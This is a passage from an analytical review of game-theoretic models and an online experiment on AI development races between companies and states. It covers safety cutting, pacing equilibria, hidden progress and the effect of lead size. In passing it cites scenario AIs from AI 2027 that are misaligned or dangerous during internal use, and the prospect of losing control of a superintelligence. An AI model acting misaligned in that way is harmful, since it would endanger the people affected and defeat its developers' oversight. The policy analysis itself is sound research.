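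Because teams choose only once, they can't punish a rival for cutting safety or reward it for restraint, as they can in models with repeated moves. The follower also can't attack the leader. If the follower's enmity is below 1, it gains from falling further behind, because the winner becomes more careful. With an enmity of 0.5, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the follower's average payoff from 0.1 to 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that a wide lead would provoke a preventive war.

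### Races that luck can decide

The assumption that the highest score always wins exaggerates the effect of a narrow lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a contest between two states in which luck plays a part. The state with the better score is more likely to win, and its chances follow the curve from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with m, the decisiveness of the race, in place of 1/σ. At m = 0 both states are equally likely to win, and as m grows the result approaches the original model, in which the better score always wins.

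Solving the equations for an enmity of 1, public capabilities and m = 5, which Emery-Xu and colleagues treat as moderate, gives these results:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk | Risk if the highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 54% | 59% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 69% | 47% | 50% |
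| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 80% | 17% | 0% |

A tied race is still dangerous, but disaster is no longer certain, because cutting safety doesn't guarantee victory. A small lead hardly reduces the risk. Moving from a tie to a lead of 0.1 lowers it by about one percentage point, compared with ten in the original model.

Luck also makes the follower a source of danger. As the lead grows, the leader becomes more careful and the follower less so, because the follower wins less often and has less to lose by taking a risk. At a lead of 1, about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from races the follower wins, so a policy that only makes the leader safer would leave most of that risk in place. But the follower's recklessness depends on high enmity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it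 catches up.

The effect of information also depends on luck. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6, where luck matters less. As luck becomes more important, states in a close race gain less from undercutting each other on safety, so they quickly become more careful. A state that can't see its rival's capability changes its behaviour more slowly. Publishing capabilities may therefore help early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and do harm near the end.

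Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important fission results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to build a bomb sooner. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was improbable, but he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test.

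The example only partly fits the model. The United States carried out that test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose. In the model, a leader whose only rival is far behind takes every precaution. The project's leaders did not, so a narrow lead can't have been their only reason for haste.

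Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare several later races. The United States was close behind when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, and it hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a similar race, although it had hostile relations with both superpowers. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. The satellite launch and the secret bomb program also differed in many other ways.

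Another extension lets the loser cause a disaster too. This seems realistic for AI, since a follower could lose control of its own system before or after the leader finishes. Each state has less reason to be careful, because its caution reduces only its own share of the risk. If both states contribute equally to safety, neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and enmity is 1, each may choose only half as much safety as when only the winner's choice counts.

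### Adding more developers

In the original model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With public capabilities from 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 42% with two teams, 53% with three and 67% with five. The average gap between the best two teams shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But for a given gap, the number of teams makes no difference, because the leader only has to worry about its nearest rival. A long lead over China therefore doesn't help a company with a close American rival, provided both rivals have the same enmity.

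However, adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams are careless, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they still race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

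Dziuda explained why to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches: a company that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well stay and hope to win. If winning is worth 1, a catastrophe costs every company 3, and AGI has a 40% chance of causing one, even the winner loses 0.6 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3). If the others continue, a company that quits loses 1.2 on average, while one that stays with a one-in-three chance of winning loses 1.0. All the companies would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by quitting alone. This could explain why some executives ask for regulation while they invest billions in development.

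The number of companies also determines whether limits on computing power would help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the point where AGI becomes a losing prospect. With few companies, extra resources may make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster.

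In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company decides once how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%.

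Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each company wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the hazard (the monthly chance of catastrophe if none has happened yet) that its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average falls to 44% when racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

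Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then calculates how strongly the contest must reward speed to make them do so. The results therefore don't show that companies race this hard. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The companies start even, so the model can't show how a longer lead would affect the race.

The models differ on how much one careful company can slow the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and her co-authors expect that if one company convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals will slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

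### Sharing the prize

If companies cut safety mainly to win the prize, sharing the prize more widely should lead them to cut less, even when the lead stays the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this with a proposal that companies promise to give a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Losing then matters less to a company, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the loser also values.

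They add two numbers to the original model. One is τ, the share of the prize that companies pledge. The other is d, which measures how bad a company thinks the donations are, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge reduces enmity from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

With d at 0.4, the race with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1 has an 80% risk of disaster if the companies pledge nothing. If they pledge half the prize, enmity falls to about 0.31 and the risk to 68%. If they pledge 87%, enmity falls to 0.1, which equals the lead, and the winner takes every precaution. The winner's average payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65 even though it gives most of the prize away, because it no longer faces an 80% risk of disaster.

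Companies might therefore sign out of self-interest. In a race between two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 2, Bova and colleagues find that both would agree to pledge the entire prize before knowing who was ahead, as long as they considered the donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. The agreement would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no company could benefit from the others' pledges without making its own.

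Enforcement is a more serious problem. A company that wins a decisive advantage might be powerful enough to ignore the courts, and no court could force the United States or China to share military power. The winner must also be able to divide the prize, which is easier with profits than with control over the future.

According to Bova and colleagues, companies in a close race often have more reason to sign an agreement once they know their positions. But by signing, a leader far enough ahead to take every precaution anyway would give up part of its prize without making its AI any safer.

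## Models in which rivals respond to each other over time

In one-shot models, a close race is dangerous because a developer can win by being slightly less careful than its rival, and the rival has no chance to react. Real developers see their rivals' releases and can speed up, slow down or stop in response many times before anyone reaches superintelligence. In some models that allow for this, a close race makes developers more careful.

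Most of these models leave out the size of the lead. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study developers who start level and can get ahead only by cutting safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms also start level, and a lead appears only when one stops for good. The companies in Gan's model are identical and choose their speed once, although Gan also calculates how the others would respond if one held back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a lead, but both sides move only once. Only *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), combines a lead of any size with rivals who keep responding to each other, so it is the most relevant to the two-month argument.

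### Short races and long races

In the model by Han and colleagues, a safe developer pays for precautions in every round and needs W rounds to finish the race. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and works s times as fast, so it needs W/s rounds. Every round brings some income from AI products, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize. But an unsafe developer has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and it loses a round's income if inspectors catch it in that round. A third kind of developer starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to imitate the strategy that earns the most.

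In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe developers can each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers can expect the same half s times sooner, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p. They would therefore both be better off playing safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

If cutting safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this means a risk above 33%. But safe play spreads only if it also does well against unsafe rivals. Suppose half of a developer's rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which averages a quarter. An unsafe developer averages three-quarters, and gets it s times sooner. Safe play therefore wins out only if

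p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78% when s is 1.5. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers drift into unsafe play even though it leaves all of them worse off. With more than two developers this range gets wider, because it takes only one unsafe developer to beat all the safe ones.

Copying the rival does not help in a short race. By the time the copier responds, its unsafe rival is one round ahead, which is enough to win, and matching the rival's speed does not close the gap.

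In a long race, the prize is too far away to matter much. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per round. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe play takes over in the short race, and safe and copying developers take over in the long one. Copying works in the long race because losing one round out of a million matters little, and after that the unsafe developer is no faster.

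Long races can even make developers more careful than is in their collective interest. Under Han and colleagues' payoffs, with a 10% chance of getting caught, copying a rival beats unsafe play once the risk of a setback exceeds about 25%. Yet below a risk of about 50%, developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races. This advice is weak for two reasons. The payoffs seem to overstate the benefit of copying, because a developer that copies an unsafe rival does not face the rival's risk of a setback. And the welfare they want to raise is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race whom a disaster could kill.

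Developers start level in both cases, but they are closer to the finish in one than in the other. Whether AI is a short race depends on whether there is a finish at all. A company that expects a decisive advantage within a few generations of models is in a short race, while one that expects decades of competition over products has much more reason to protect its income and reputation.

### When a leader can afford to wait

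*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits as long as nothing goes wrong, and each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. A safety threshold, like Carlsmith's safety range, marks the highest capability that people can handle safely. Safety research raises this threshold at a steady speed g, which is below 1, so a firm at full speed eventually overtakes it.

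There is no danger as long as the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard, and a disaster would permanently end their profits. The hazard depends only on the more advanced system, so the follower can catch up without increasing it.

This makes an unusual kind of restraint possible, in which the leader deliberately gives up its lead. In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, the follower always races. The leader can stop, or advance only as fast as the threshold, while the follower catches up. Once they are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed g and stay safe.

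It does so because the alternative is worse. If both firms race instead of pacing, they gain an extra 1 − g of capability each month. Each firm's own progress raises its profit by α per unit of capability and its rival's progress lowers it by β, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the monthly growth of profits. In exchange, the firms accept a hazard. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this as the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing one. The pacing profile is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, if the effective hazard is at least

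(1 − g)(α − β).

If safety research moves at half speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.04, this is 0.02, or 2% a month. That hazard adds up to a 21% chance of disaster within a year, so firms that care only about profit will tolerate a lot of danger before they hold back.

A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress will hurt it in any case, so by slowing down it gives up the full α on each unit of capability. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this cutoff is 5% a month. There are then three possibilities:

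- If the hazard is below 2% a month, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint between level firms is not.
- If it is between 2% and 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 5%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the rival is not, because a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down at least briefly.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slightly ahead of its rival slows down to stay at the threshold. If the rival also slows down once it catches up, both firms stay safe. If the rival continues at full speed, the leader has to start racing again and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to deter it from slowing down.

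Fiercer competition widens this middle range. If β rises from 0.06 to 0.09 while α stays at 0.10, the lower cutoff falls from 2% to 0.5% a month and the upper one stays at 5%. When each firm's gains come almost entirely at the other's expense, racing together earns them very little, so they have more reason to agree to slow down, though neither has more reason to slow down alone.

### Why a shorter lead can help

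Fudenberg and Koh prove that a wider gap can make a leader race when it would otherwise have waited, but never the reverse. While the leader waits, the follower's progress reduces the leader's profits. This period is short when the lead is small, and both firms then settle into the safe pace. A large lead makes it much longer, so the leader may prefer to keep racing and accept the danger.

Their formulas let us calculate the largest lead the leader would be willing to give up. The table uses the same numbers as before and places the leader exactly at the safety threshold. It assumes that the hazard is constant above the threshold and that firms discount future profits by 6% a month.

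| Monthly hazard above the threshold | Longest lead the leader would give up |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.2% | 0.8 months |
| 2.5% | 2.1 months |
| 3% | 4.5 months |
| 4% | 10.7 months |
| 5% or more | Any lead |

At a hazard of 2.5% a month, a leader two months ahead waits for its rival, while a leader nine months ahead races. The nine-month leader would wait only if the hazard rose to about 3.8% a month. This is the opposite of the two-month argument, in which a longer lead gives the developer time to be careful.

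The main reason for the reversal is that coming second costs a firm only part of its profits. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders believe they will lose control of the future if DeepCent overtakes them, so they could never plan to let it catch up. The firms in this model also expect the follower to slow down once it catches up. If OpenBrain expected DeepCent to continue at full speed, it would have little to gain by waiting.

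Another optimistic assumption in the model is that the follower can catch up safely. This requires the follower to know as much about safety as the leader, but DeepCent's AI is misaligned even when it is behind OpenBrain's. The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. OpenBrain had only ambiguous evidence about Agent-4, and if two companies disagreed about where the danger began, each might think the other was racing.

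Even if these assumptions hold, restraint has to begin before capability gets far ahead of safety. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so a leader far above the threshold would have to wait a long time, at considerable risk, for safety research to catch up. Beyond a certain distance, the leader races forever instead. Faster safety research helps by lowering the two cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, they would fall from 2% and 5% a month to 0.8% and 2%.

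### Progress that rivals cannot see

All of this depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms whose new systems become public only after a fixed delay. During that delay, a firm can race while its rival thinks it is pacing. If the delay is six months and g is 0.5, the firm can build a secret lead equal to three months of work at full speed. It keeps that lead even after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

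Level firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, whatever the delay, and they always can if it is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest tolerable delay is 1.7 months at a hazard of 2.2% a month and 4.3 months at 2.5%. A delay of three and a half months, like the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would rule out pacing at 2.2% but not at 2.5%.

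As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting independent evaluators inside companies track unreleased systems and reveal progress before deployment. In the one-shot model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, knowing each other's capabilities often made developers more reckless, because they could use the information only to decide how much safety to cut. When developers move repeatedly, they can also use this information to check that a rival is still holding back and respond if it is not.

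In the model, a system does no harm until its owner deploys it, which probably makes secret racing look too attractive. Agent-4 was dangerous while OpenBrain was still using it internally, and a firm that expected danger during internal use would have more reason not to race in secret.

*Racing to Ruin* shows how much speed of detection matters when a firm can't restart after it stops. Two firms start level and advance at the same speed until one stops. Only developing new systems is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely profit from the systems they already have. Each wants the other to stop but fears being the only one to stop.

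If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends by the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed, mistakenly, that its rival was about to stop too and leave it with a lasting advantage. By then, a firm can safely stop first because it knows the other will immediately follow.

Perfect visibility prevents an endless race, but the firms can still stop at a very dangerous point. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially. If each firm got half the market regardless of its capability, both would stop after 1.0 units of time, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, there is an equilibrium in which they continue for 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster rises to 78%.

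When firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues, and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. Learning sooner rules out endless racing, but each firm then prefers to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. The race therefore continues past the point where it would have ended if each firm could see perfectly what the other was doing.

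Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. At an intermediate level of trust, they may stop immediately or never. Faster detection can then worsen outcomes up to a point before improving them, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A modest improvement in monitoring might therefore undermine an agreement that a large improvement would support.

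### A danger that everyone shares

Gan's two reasons for racing, the contest for the prize and the hazard each company imposes on the others, are hard to separate.

His three racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8%. If the rule also required companies to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, the chance would be 4.1%.

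The companies behave so differently because they put different values on a month of delay. When they are racing, another month would lower the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because researchers would learn more about safety before dangerous systems arrived. An industry acting together would accept any delay that saved at least 0.25 points per month, since the only cost to it is receiving its profits later. A single company does not accept a delay until it saves 8.3 points. Gan divides that figure into three parts:

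| Reason for demanding more from a month of delay | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.25 |
| The company ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates | 0.50 |
| The company loses ground in the contest for customers | 7.50 |

Which force matters more depends on which is removed first, because the contest and the ignored hazard multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will act as though every advantage of speed, including its advantage in the contest, were three times as large. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which makes the contest look overwhelming. But removing the ignored hazard first lowers it to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the common rule's improvement attributable to the contest.

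Companies race even when a lead is neither decisive nor very valuable, because each thinks it can gain a little on the others while giving up very little. If three companies are level, each has a one-third chance of winning the commercial prize. By Gan's formula, a company ahead of two level rivals has a 37% chance with a two-month lead, about 50% with a nine-month lead, and 55% with a one-year lead.

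In the model, adding rivals also raises the risk of catastrophe, even when no company has a lead. Two companies would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance.

### Why holding back alone achieves little

If one of Gan's three companies cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the level the common rule would require, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about 27% of what it would be if all three companies followed the rule.

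Even this improvement comes mostly from the company no longer adding to the hazard. Each company creates a third of the hazard, so the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had not responded. Their response lowers it by only another four points. A smaller cut, to 10% of computing power, lowers the chance to 68%.

A promise by all three companies to slow down would also fail without enforcement. At the slower pace, a month of delay reduces the hazard only slightly, and each company could gain on the others by speeding up again. For this reason, Gan argues that the White House Accord, which commits companies to safety controls but does not limit their speed, would leave the race as fast as before. More safety work might even speed it up. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety, the companies would raise the share used for capability research from 50%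 to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

In Gan's model, full sharing of research would remove the pressure even without a limit on speed. If every company had to publish each discovery about capability immediately, a company that worked harder would advance its rivals as much as itself and could not pull ahead. Its work would also increase the danger of the one set of systems they all depended on, so it could no longer ignore the part of the hazard that came from its rivals' systems. The companies would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

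This is an ideal case. Even a short delay before publication would give the discoverer a head start, and companies would be tempted to keep their best ideas private. Rivals abroad could also read everything, so American companies that shared all their findings would give up their lead over China unless Chinese companies did the same. The model also includes only catastrophes caused by the race itself, so it omits the danger of giving powerful methods to terrorists or criminals.

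### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. Like the 18 months and the 75%, the 40% chance of catastrophe that Gan uses to estimate how much safety work achieves comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Nobody has measured any of these. The contest unsurprisingly turns out to be strong, because Gan sets its strength so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research.

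The calculation fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, because no strength of contest then makes companies choose 50%. The catastrophe risk is concentrated in so few months that rushing through them becomes safer in one respect, since companies spend less time with dangerous systems. With the contest at its original strength, Gan finds that companies would spend 95% on research if the period were nine or 12 months. A 12-month period is within the range of the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts, which run from nine to 18 months.

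The calculation also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and the ignored hazard are then enough to push companies past 50% without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These are not directly comparable, since the model's figure is for a full-speed race and should be higher. But someone who thought a full-speed race carried a 10% risk could not use this model to estimate how much of the haste came from competition for customers.

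The pace under the common rule is also hard to take literally. Companies would have to cut their research computing by a factof about 800 and rely on the growth of computing power for further progress. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, they would spend 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, a much smaller improvement. The direction of these results is more believable than their size.

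### When closeness leads to restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* can be used to separate two effects of a lead, because it models both whether a joint pause would hold and whether the leader would pause alone. Each of two countries chooses once between pausing and racing, and a country that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control. Winning safely is worth 1, coming second 0 and losing control −C. The table gives the values of C above which each kind of pause is stable when the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology, σ, is low (0.1).

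| Lead | A joint pause holds | The leader pauses even if the follower races |
|---|---|---|
| None | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| σ | C above 2.8 | C above 4.3 |
| 2σ | C above 3.6 | C above 1.4 |

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause alone, as in the two-month argument, because the leader will probably win anyway. But a longer lead also makes the follower less willing to join. A follower that would almost certainly lose under a joint pause gives up little by racing, so only a greater fear of losing control would stop it. With a lead of 2σ and C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this outcome "Subversion".

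When the two countries are level, each refuses to pause alone unless it thinks losing control would be extremely bad, so level rivals are in the greatest danger if they can't coordinate. But they can keep a joint pause at a much lower value of C than unequal rivals could. For C between 1.6 and 8.9, racing together and pausing together are both stable.

Whether developers can coordinate depends on how much one would gain by speeding up before its rival responded. In a short race, a developer can win by being careless for one round. When companies share every discovery, speed can't put one of them ahead, so being level is perfectly safe. Between these extremes, a close race favours restraint if developers can see each other's progress, respond quickly and survive coming second, and if both think the danger is serious, but it favours recklessness if a small secret advantage could decide the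 race permanently.

The leading American companies meet only some of these conditions. They are close enough that none would give up much by letting another catch up, and several of their leaders say they fear losing control. But a company can keep a model private for longer than the time separating it from its rivals, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so companies can't tell from each other's products whether their rivals are holding back, or even who is ahead.

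The problem would get worse if AI sped up its own development. If research moved ten times faster, three and a half months of hidden work would equal almost three years at the human pace. A delay in detecting violations that was once too short to tempt anyone to break an agreement could then be long enough to win the race. Close rivals would find it easier to start pacing before such a speedup, and they would need much faster ways of checking on each other to continue once it began.

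## Experiments and role-playing games

The models in the last two sections describe how developers would act if they correctly calculated what served them best. People in a real race may behave differently, for example by copying a rival when it doesn't help them or by taking risks because they hate to lose. Researchers have looked for such behavior by paying volunteers to play a simple racing game and by asking groups to role-play an AI crisis.

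### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The game resembles the theoretical model by Han and colleagues, but nobody knows when the race will end. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. A race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, because each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize.

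Unsafe development also pays more straight away. If both players choose Safe in a round, each earns 1 unit, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But choosing Unsafe also risks a setback that wipes out everything the player has earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 20% risk. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, can suffer a setback.

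The payoffs imply these average earnings, in units:

| How the players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe (each earns) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe (each earns) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against an always Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against an always Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the players have no collective reason to play Safe. Above about 13%, both would do better if they stayed Safe, but each is tempted to play Unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice adds only a 10% risk and raises the player's average earnings from 59 units to about 99. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues,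 a player in a close race can win by being only slightly less careful than its rival.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people. The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 of them, in 172 pairs, made from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and the gamble a person picked in a separate test did not predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

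The researchers added the 10% group later, because the first results did not fit their original model and a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Players in this group did choose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played in different months. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the higher rate of Unsafe choices may partly reflect who took part.

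All the findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their hypotheses had failed. Searching a data set this way increases the chance of finding a coincidental pattern, so these findings are weak evidence until another experiment replicates them.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe rather than Safe by about 1.8, so a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

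The estimate is smaller in the kind of analysis the researchers preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds rise by only a third, and the result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from one player reacting to the other.

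### Ahead or behind

Race position had a weaker and more complicated effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If a player who was tied would choose Unsafe half the time, a player one step behind would do so about 57% of the time and a player one step ahead about 43%. The effect is a little smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice.

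The effect also reverses when the player's own last choice was Unsafe. Adding up the coefficients gives the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead:

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

So players who had just been careful took more risks if they were behind, and players who had just been reckless were, if anything, more likely to stay reckless if they were ahead. The difference between the first and third rows is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the two increases may not differ from zero.

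Players chose Unsafe more often than Safe, so the bottom half of the table covers more than half of their decisions. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all situations, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly so. The paper's title, which attributes unsafe development to falling behind, is therefore stronger than its evidence. Falling behind seems to have made players who had been playing safe more likely to choose Unsafe, but leaders did not become more careful in general.

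Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the leaders included many people who were inclined to take risks anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that, for this kind of reason, their estimates do not establish cause and effect. An experiment that gave one player a head start at random would avoid this problem.

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the followers' behaviour to fear of falling behind, but a player who had given up on the prize would also have reason to choose Unsafe, because it paid more each round and the loser bore no risk. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other chooses Safe once and then Unsafe for the rest of the race. The second player stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 units on average. With a maximum risk of 90%, the winner averages only 11.8, because it usually suffers a setback. Coming second on purpose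 then earns more, and it would look the same in the data as an attempt to catch up.

### How well the experiment fits the two-month argument

In the two-month argument, the leader cuts safety because the follower is close. The experiment mostly drew attention instead to the follower, who takes risks because it is behind. This fits OpenBrain's decision in *AI 2027* less well than it fits the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a follower becomes less careful as it falls further behind.

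The same data provide only weak evidence about leaders, because the analysis fits one straight line through leaders and followers together. The estimate implies that, after mutual Safe play, a player half a step ahead is more likely to choose Unsafe than one two steps ahead, as the two-month argument would predict. But the line would slope downwards among the leaders even if only the followers had responded to their position. Comparing narrow and wide leads among leaders alone would be a much better test.

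In the experiment, a setback also harms only the player who took the risks, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could kill the leader, the follower and everyone outside the race. Shared danger could make players more or less cautious. Some might take fewer risks to protect other people, while others might take more, reasoning that a reckless rival has already exposed them to disaster and that their own caution would protect them from only part of it.

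The experiment also can't show whether rivalry itself makes people careless, because everyone in it had a rival and the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among its limitations. A comparison group without rivals, but with the same pay for speed and the same risk, would show how much of the 58% came from competition and how much from the extra pay. The sums were also small, and a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake and a safety team to listen to might be more careful or more reckless than someone playing for £2.

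### Earlier experiments on contests

Economists had already run many experiments on risk-taking in contests. In the studies Fernández Domingos and Han cite, people often took greater risks when it could improve their position relative to others, when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took more of the prize. The effects varied with the contest's rules and with each person's standing, gender, and previous wins or losses. Few of these studies resemble a technology race, in which each risky step brings immediate progress but adds to an accumulating danger. The closest may be a repeated patent race that Daniel Zizzo described in 2002.

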